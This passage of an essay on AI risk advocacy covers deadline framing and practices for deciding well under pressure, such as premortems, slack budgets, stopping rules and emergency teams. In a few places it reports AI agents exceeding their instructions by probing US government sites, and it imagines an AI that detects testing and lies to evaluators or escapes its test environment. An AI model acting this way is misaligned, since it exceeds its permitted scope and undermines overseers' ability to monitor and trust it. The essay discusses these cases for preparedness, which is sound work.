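Activists against nuclear weapons, for example, often presented nuclear war as the end of everything. Hodder and Martin argue that this left them unprepared for a limited nuclear war, and compare them to a fire brigade that warns about fires but never trains to fight one. A few bombs in the Middle East or South Asia might kill from tens of thousands to a few million people without threatening humanity's survival. Governments might then suppress dissent and prepare for a worse war. Public revulsion could also give campaigners an exceptional chance to get rid of nuclear weapons, but only if they had prepared for it.

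AI risk advocates who think only about human extinction could make the same mistake. If an AI system caused a disaster that killed 10,000 people, governments might want proposals within days, and a group that had spent years arguing that AI could kill everyone might have none ready. Jurkovic's plan to lobby the federal government after a severe incident depends on someone having already prepared such proposals. However, Hodder and Martin's explanation is a judgment about history, and activists might have been unprepared simply because they had little money and few staff.

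### 2030 and 2027

The closest AI equivalent of the 2030 climate deadline is 2027. The IPCC gave a range of more than 20 years, and headlines used the earliest date. Similarly, the title *AI 2027* names a year earlier than its authors' median estimates. Both reported the uncertainty in the details, but the single year was much easier to remember. Forecasters who want people to understand the uncertainty need to put it in the headline as well as the text.

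Politicians can warn about AI without naming a year. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. His warning sets no date that could pass and damage his credibility, but this also makes it harder to test. In McHugh and colleagues' terms, an agreement that requires companies to change how they develop AI could be a treatment, while one that only affirms human control would be closer to a placebo.

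Deadlines for human extinction create an additional problem, because nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast and people can only look back on deadlines that passed safely. If the true chance of extinction is 20% in each of the next three years, someone who warns about it accurately still has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing all three years pass safely, and critics may say each time that the warning was false.

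AI forecasters can partly avoid this by also predicting events they expect before a catastrophe. For example, METR's measurements of how much AI speeds up research can show whether a forecaster was right while there is still time to act.

### Where the comparison fails

In May 2023, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI might turn out to be a more urgent danger than climate change. He added that it's easy to say what people should do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but that it isn't at all clear what they should do about AI.

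Emergency language is less useful for AI than for climate. A city that declares a climate emergency can insulate its buildings and buy electric buses, and each tonne of emissions it avoids helps a little. The same city could do much less after declaring an AI emergency, because a few companies and national governments make most of the important decisions.

Climate change is also easier to measure. Scientists can record how much the planet has warmed, and they know that peak warming rises roughly in line with total carbon dioxide emissions. Researchers can measure what AI systems do today, but experts such as Kokotajlo and Erdil, who have access to much the same evidence, disagree by a decade or more about when AI will automate all work.

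In one respect, though, deadlines suit AI risk better than climate change. Asayama and colleagues object to climate deadlines because the climate has no cliff edge, so cutting emissions is still worthwhile after 2030. Losing control of a superintelligence could be one, since people might never regain control. AI risk advocates therefore have a better reason to talk about a last chance, though they know much less about when it will come.

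Nuclear war may be a closer comparison to AI risk than climate change is, because it would probably be sudden and nobody knows when it might happen. Hodder and Martin describe one clear success against nuclear weapons, the mass movement of the late 1950s, which led to a partial ban on testing in 1963. It focused mainly on fallout from weapons tests, a harm that was already happening and had an obvious remedy. In the 1980s, campaigners who described nuclear war as the ultimate catastrophe failed to convey their sense of crisis to governments. Two episodes can't establish a rule, and the public lost interest after the 1963 treaty too. But both episodes fit Hodder and Martin's view that telling people a problem is bigger and more urgent won't get them to do more unless they can see a practical way to act.

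## Which practices protect deliberation when the urgency is real?

People who think the danger is close still have to choose between plans, sometimes within days. Several practices may keep pressure from making those choices worse. Some improve a single decision, others keep part of the week free or make it easier to abandon a plan, and drills prepare people to act well in a crisis. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, business and surgery, so the case for using them in AI risk work depends on how similar it is to those fields.

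### Judging apart, then together

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) is about unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree. At one insurance company, two underwriters pricing the same case typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. The book uses the term "decision hygiene" for routine steps that reduce errors in judgment without anyone knowing in advance which errors they will prevent, much as handwashing prevents infections that nobody has identified.

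Before any discussion of a large decision, team members write down their own estimates. They then agree on a handful of factors to assess, which for a grant might be the applicant's record, the chance of finishing in time and the chance that the work will speed up AI. They assess each factor separately, if possible with different people who don't see each other's findings. They discuss the overall decision only when all the assessments are in. Intuition is welcome at that point, because it can draw on all the evidence.

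Averaging private estimates reduces noise but leaves shared bias unchanged. In the book's formula, the average squared error equals the square of the shared bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose the members of a team overrate a bill's chances by 10 percentage points on average, and their estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20. One person's typical error is about 22 points (√(10² + 20²)). Averaging five independent estimates cuts it to about 13. If the members have read the same forecasts and their deviations have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to about 18. People in AI risk work read many of the same things, so an estimate from outside the community may help more than another one from inside.

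Evidence is mixed on whether discussion spoils independence. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) found that seeing other people's guesses made answers more alike without making the group more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that groups became more accurate when everyone had similar influence, but could become less accurate when one person was at the center of the network. Private estimates are therefore most useful in a team with a forceful director.

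The best evidence for assessing factors separately comes from job interviews. Sackett and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed decades of hiring research and found that structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. But employers eventually learn who did well, so they can find out which traits to ask about. An AI safety funder gets much less feedback, so even a careful assessment may cover the wrong factors.

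Writing down first estimates takes minutes, but the whole procedure can take days. It is suitable for choosing next year's program but too slow for most daily decisions.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team that has a plan but hasn't yet committed to it imagines that the plan has failed completely. Each member spends a few minutes writing down possible reasons. The leader collects one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and the team revises the plan to address the most serious ones. Gary Klein, who described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak. Anyone who raises a problem is doing the exercise well, whereas in an ordinary meeting they might seem disloyal.

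In a 1989 experiment, *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who treated an outcome as certain gave longer explanations with more concrete events. The experiment did not test whether the explanations were correct, so Klein's article overstates the result when it credits the experiment with showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

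Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. That is an improvement only if they were too confident before, and the experiment couldn't test whether the plan would have worked. Premortems are an easy way to collect objections, but there is little evidence that they lead to better decisions.

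People worried about AI often imagine catastrophe, but in a premortem they imagine their own part in it. Half an hour is enough for a group campaigning for a law to imagine first that the law failed to pass, and then that it passed and made things worse. The second exercise addresses sign uncertainty (whether the law would help or harm), which a team focused on winning votes can easily forget.

### Room for three surprises

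Raemon's *My slack budget* proposes a weekly rule for slack, which is to keep enough spare capacity to absorb three surprise problems a week without dipping into reserves. A surprise might be an unexpected bill, an illness or a friend in trouble. Reserves are anything that doesn't replenish within a week, such as savings or the goodwill people use up by calling in favors.

The number three comes from Raemon's experience of having three surprises in one week at least a couple of times a year. Raemon wrote the post after a week with four. A simple model suggests why room for fewer might not be enough. If surprises arrive independently at an average of one a week, a person with room for one will be overwhelmed in about 14 weeks of the year. Room for two reduces this to about four weeks, and room for three to about one. Real surprises often cause each other, as when an illness leads to a missed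 deadline, so bad weeks will be more common than in the model.

To apply the rule, people count how many surprises they could handle this week, and drop or postpone commitments if they could handle fewer than three. They should also be wary of small favors that might grow. Raemon gives the example of tasks that each have a 10% chance of turning into something much larger. Someone who accepts ten of them has a 65% chance that at least one will grow (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

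The rule limits how much people can take on. One reader liked it but had never met its standard, and felt that sticking to it would rule out doing anything meaningful. Another pointed out that people won't always use their slack, so some of it will look wasted. A third suggested filling the gaps with projects that are easy to put down, which puts some of that time to use. A researcher might read or tidy old code, but someone who fills every gap loses the unplanned attention that Raemon later came to value most.

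Raemon found the rule hard to follow. In a later review of the post, Raemon described spending a year on the edge of the budget, often overwhelmed. Recovery took several months and meant giving up some important things. It would probably have taken longer if a friend hadn't quoted the rule back. In the review, Raemon stands by the principle but treats the number as a starting point for others to test.

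### A day off with strict rules

People who keep a slack budget have to decide every week how much to take on, and those who feel that the world is in danger may always decide that they can manage one more task. A fixed rule removes that decision. In *Sabbath hard and go home*, Ben Hoffman argues for something close to the traditional Jewish Sabbath, with no writing, cooking or driving for one day a week. Hoffman had thought these rules silly until a camping trip without a spare phone battery. With the phone mostly off, Hoffman was soon able to think about problems that had been too overwhelming the day before. Someone who kept a Sabbath would get a chance to do this within a week of noticing that something was wrong.

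Hoffman thinks the Sabbath's strictness also makes it useful as a warning sign. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath when lives are at stake, but someone who has to break it every week should consider that they may be living in a permanent emergency, and that this is not all right.

Altruists who work on AI risk could claim the exception every week, since they believe billions of lives are at stake. To keep the rule meaningful, they would have to ask whether doing this particular task today rather than tomorrow could plausibly save anyone. The exception would then cover an engineer whose monitoring system has just failed, but not someone answering email about next month's conference.

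A day without work doesn't guarantee time to think. Jason Green-Lowe, who commented on the essay, estimated that an Orthodox Sabbath full of prayers, meals and songs leaves about two hours of free time. Zvi Mowshowitz observed a looser version because of family and other commitments, but kept moving it closer to the original. He wrote that people can tell themselves a bit of writing is really leisure, so a blanket ban protects them better than judging each case.

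Hoffman's evidence is personal, but a study of management consultants is consistent with it. *Making Time Off Predictable—and Required* (Perlow and Porter, 2009) describes how the researchers persuaded teams at the Boston Consulting Group to give every member a fixed period off each week, such as one evening without email. The consultants became more satisfied with their jobs and talked more openly about how to organize the work, and clients did not complain of worse service. Planning how to cover for each other may have helped as much as the time off. The study did not test whether anyone's strategy improved.

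A strict Sabbath takes one working day in seven from someone who works every day, but no working time from someone who already takes Sundays off and spends them reading AI news.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A team with free time to reconsider its plan may still not do so. It can commit itself beforehand by writing down what it expects the plan to achieve, when it will check, what result would make it stop, and who will judge. For example, a policy group might decide in January that it will stop writing briefings if no legislator's office has used one by June. CFAR's three-monthly reviews follow a similar idea. This practice takes perhaps an afternoon each quarter. A more serious drawback is that the team will sometimes abandon a plan that was about to work.

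Choosing the condition early matters because people tend to put more into a failing project they chose themselves. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways to reduce this. People put less into a losing investment if they had set a minimum target in advance and planned to change course if they missed it. Judging people by how they made the decision instead of by the result also helped. The experiment used an imaginary business, so nobody risked their career by abandoning a product.

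Reviews work best when some are scheduled by date and others are triggered by events. A quarterly review may come too late when forecasts move by years within a few months, so a group could also agree to meet after certain events, such as a new METR estimate of how fast AI research is speeding up. But if every model release counts as an event, the group will be back on the treadmill that Amabile's diary study linked to uncreative days.

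OpenAI has recently used a precise rule for stopping training and a vaguer one for restarting it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior during training. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately. This means nobody has to win an argument for pausing while staff are still unsure.

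In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but outsiders can't check whether a company is confident enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, comes closer to a usable condition by proposing that a structured safety document be required before any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. By late October, the company had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after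 security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted four weeks at most, which is a modest delay even on Jurkovic's timelines, and OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

### Thinking before the emergency

Some emergencies leave no time for a premortem. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry argues that people can do much of the thinking beforehand and store it in drills and agreed procedures. Someone who has practiced cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, already knows the steps and can pay attention to the particular patient. Her other examples include mutual-aid agreements between Canadian communities and Switzerland's shelters, which have room for the whole population. Scarry rejects the idea that people in an emergency must stop thinking and obey whoever takes charge. She argues that leaders have used it to escape democratic control, above all with nuclear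 weapons.

Most of Scarry's examples are emergencies with a known remedy, and AI risk has no known remedy. Still, a large part of any crisis is predictable. People will need to know who can make a decision, whom to call and how to check an alarming report, whatever the danger turns out to be.

The best measurements of how well such preparation works come from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and the team goes through them aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and introduce themselves by name. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in Norwegian surgical departments in a random order. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied what happened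 when Ontario made hospitals report whether they used surgical checklists.

| Study | Hospitals | Complications before and after | Deaths before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 in eight countries | 11.0% and 7.0% | 1.5% and 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 in Ontario | 3.86% and 3.82% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 in Norway | 19.9% and 11.5% | 1.6% and 1.0% |

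The Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations and found no clear benefit. Its results were compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise. Hospitals there reported using the checklist almost every time, but that doesn't show that surgeons stopped to listen. The eight hospitals in the first study had local teams who trained the staff and followed the results closely, which may have produced some of the improvement. The fall in deaths in Norway could have been due to chance, but the fall in complications was clear.

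*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013) is closer to Scarry's point because it tested emergencies rather than ordinary operations. In 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery, 17 operating-room teams missed 6% of lifesaving steps when they had a checklist and 23% when they worked from memory. Because the patients were simulated, the trial couldn't measure how many lives the checklists would save, and doctors already knew which steps to list. An AI company could write a similar list for cutting off a model that has escaped its test environment, but nobody could yet write one for making a superintelligence safe.

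### A reserve for AI emergencies

*Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022) proposed a standing reserve for catastrophes of all kinds, including those involving AI. Jan Kulveit had left alignment research for a year to work on Covid-19. The forecasting project he helped run advised legislators and international bodies, but was short of project managers. It worked only because its core members already knew each other, and it could have done much better if they had trained together first.

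The plan called for 30 to 50 reservists, including scientists, lawyers and people who deal with the media, each more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A dormant organization would keep its legal papers in order and some money in the bank, and one person would watch for trouble. Once a year, the reservists would spend 7 to 14 days on an exercise or a small real problem. That is 210 to 700 days of work a year, or roughly one to three full-time jobs. The reserve would need to be larger than any team it sends out, because if each member of an eight-person team is independently 90% likely to be available, the chance that all eight are is only 43%.

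The hardest part is deciding when to call people in. The proposal calls for a clearly specified and relatively low risk threshold, but elsewhere says the bar for activation should be high. It also predicts that most of the value will come from events nobody foresees, and nobody can write a precise trigger for those. AI makes the timing harder still. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns that an AI malfunction could spread across networks in minutes and would probably look like an ordinary outage at first. Reservists who arrive two days later couldn't contain it, but they could still help a government understand what happened and choose a response, which may be where a small outside group is most useful.

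Readers of *Case for emergency response teams* pointed out that similar teams already form informally. When the European Union and a US standards agency began work on AI safety rules, people from several organizations quickly formed groups to respond. Such networks take little effort to maintain, but only people who already know each other can use them.

By October 2022 the planned team had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists. *Sentinel funding memo* later proposed a variation in which forecasters monitor events and alert a response team when they judge the risk high enough. A newer appeal, Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, reports that earlier projects sought large budgets and failed to get them. Its organizer asks a few donors for $20,000 to $50,000 each and would prefer to start without a formal institution. Starting this way is easier, but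 it leaves out much of the legal and managerial preparation that the original planners considered essential.

### Plans for governments

Governments can prepare on a larger scale. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend that the United States create an AI emergency unit, write plans for specific dangers, decide in advance what would activate them and hold regular drills. They tested existing arrangements against imagined scenarios. In one, a company's AI speeds up its research two- to threefold, then tenfold. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. The proposed remedies include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the companies. The government could set up both before anyone settles how likely the scenario is.

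*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on prevention, which it compares to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. It recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to state which tests they will run, which results would count as dangerous, and how they will respond to those results. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. China's general emergency system has four phases (prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery), and these policies would fill in the first two.

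Some duties to report incidents already have deadlines. According to Zhang and colleagues, California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

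All these plans depend on someone recognizing that a line has been crossed. In the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the AI can tell when researchers are testing it, and the evaluators don't think they would know if it was lying. A trigger based only on test results might then never activate the plan. Letting worried employees or inspectors raise the alarm gives the government a second way to activate it, but also leads to more false alarms. Drills could reveal other gaps, but a team that rehearses only one scenario may respond rigidly to a different one.

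### Forty-eight hours for a consultation

An invented example shows how a small group might use these practices. At nine on Monday morning, a government asks for views on a rule that would make AI companies report every loss-of-control incident within 24 hours. Responses are due at nine on Wednesday. A five-person policy team working eight-hour days has 80 working hours before the deadline.

| Step | What the team does with it | Hours of work |
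|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Keeps: half an hour each, before any discussion | 2.5 |
| Comparing options | Shortens: one meeting to list three options and four factors | 5 |
| Separate assessments | Shortens: one person per factor, five hours each | 20 |
| Overall judgment | Keeps: one hour, after all four assessments are in | 5 |
| Premortem | Shortens: half an hour on Tuesday morning | 2.5 |
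| Drafting and revision | Shortens: three people, answering only the main questions | 20 |
| Outside review | Shortens: one reader instead of several | 0 |
| Final checklist | Keeps: two people, 15 minutes each | 0.5 |
| New research and full agreement on wording | Drops | 0 |

The team can support the rule, oppose it or propose different deadlines for different levels of severity. Like the fast companies in Eisenhardt's study, it considers these options together instead of settling on one and defending it. The four factors are how well regulators could use the reports, how companies might avoid reporting, how much the rule would burden small developers and whether it could make anyone less safe. The fifth member handles the organization's other work during the assessments and finds an outside reader.

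In the premortem, one member imagines that companies flood the regulator with trivial reports and an official overlooks a serious one, so the team recommends a 24-hour deadline only for the most dangerous incidents. On Tuesday afternoon the outside reader finds that the draft misdescribes an existing law. The final checklist covers the facts, the numbers, the permission to publish and the correct address.

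Choosing and checking the position takes 15.5 hours, about a fifth of the available time. Research and writing take another 40, which leaves 24.5 for surprises. The team can still finish if one person falls ill and loses both days, but if two do, it will have to answer fewer questions. It can submit on Tuesday evening without anyone working through the night.

At the start, the team also agrees on when it will hold back an answer. If the assessments turn up no good evidence on a question, the team will write that it doesn't know. If the reader finds a serious error that the team can't fix by Tuesday evening, it will leave that part out. It schedules a review for two weeks later, when it can send a correction or tell officials that it has changed its mind.

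The team can do all this in 48 hours only if it has prepared. It needs a director who can approve the answer without calling a board meeting, a list of outside readers who have agreed to help at short notice, and preferably one practice run on an old consultation. None of the studies of interviews, premortems or operating rooms tested a policy team like this one. The team could learn whether its discussions help by keeping the private first answers and checking a year later how often the discussion improved on them.
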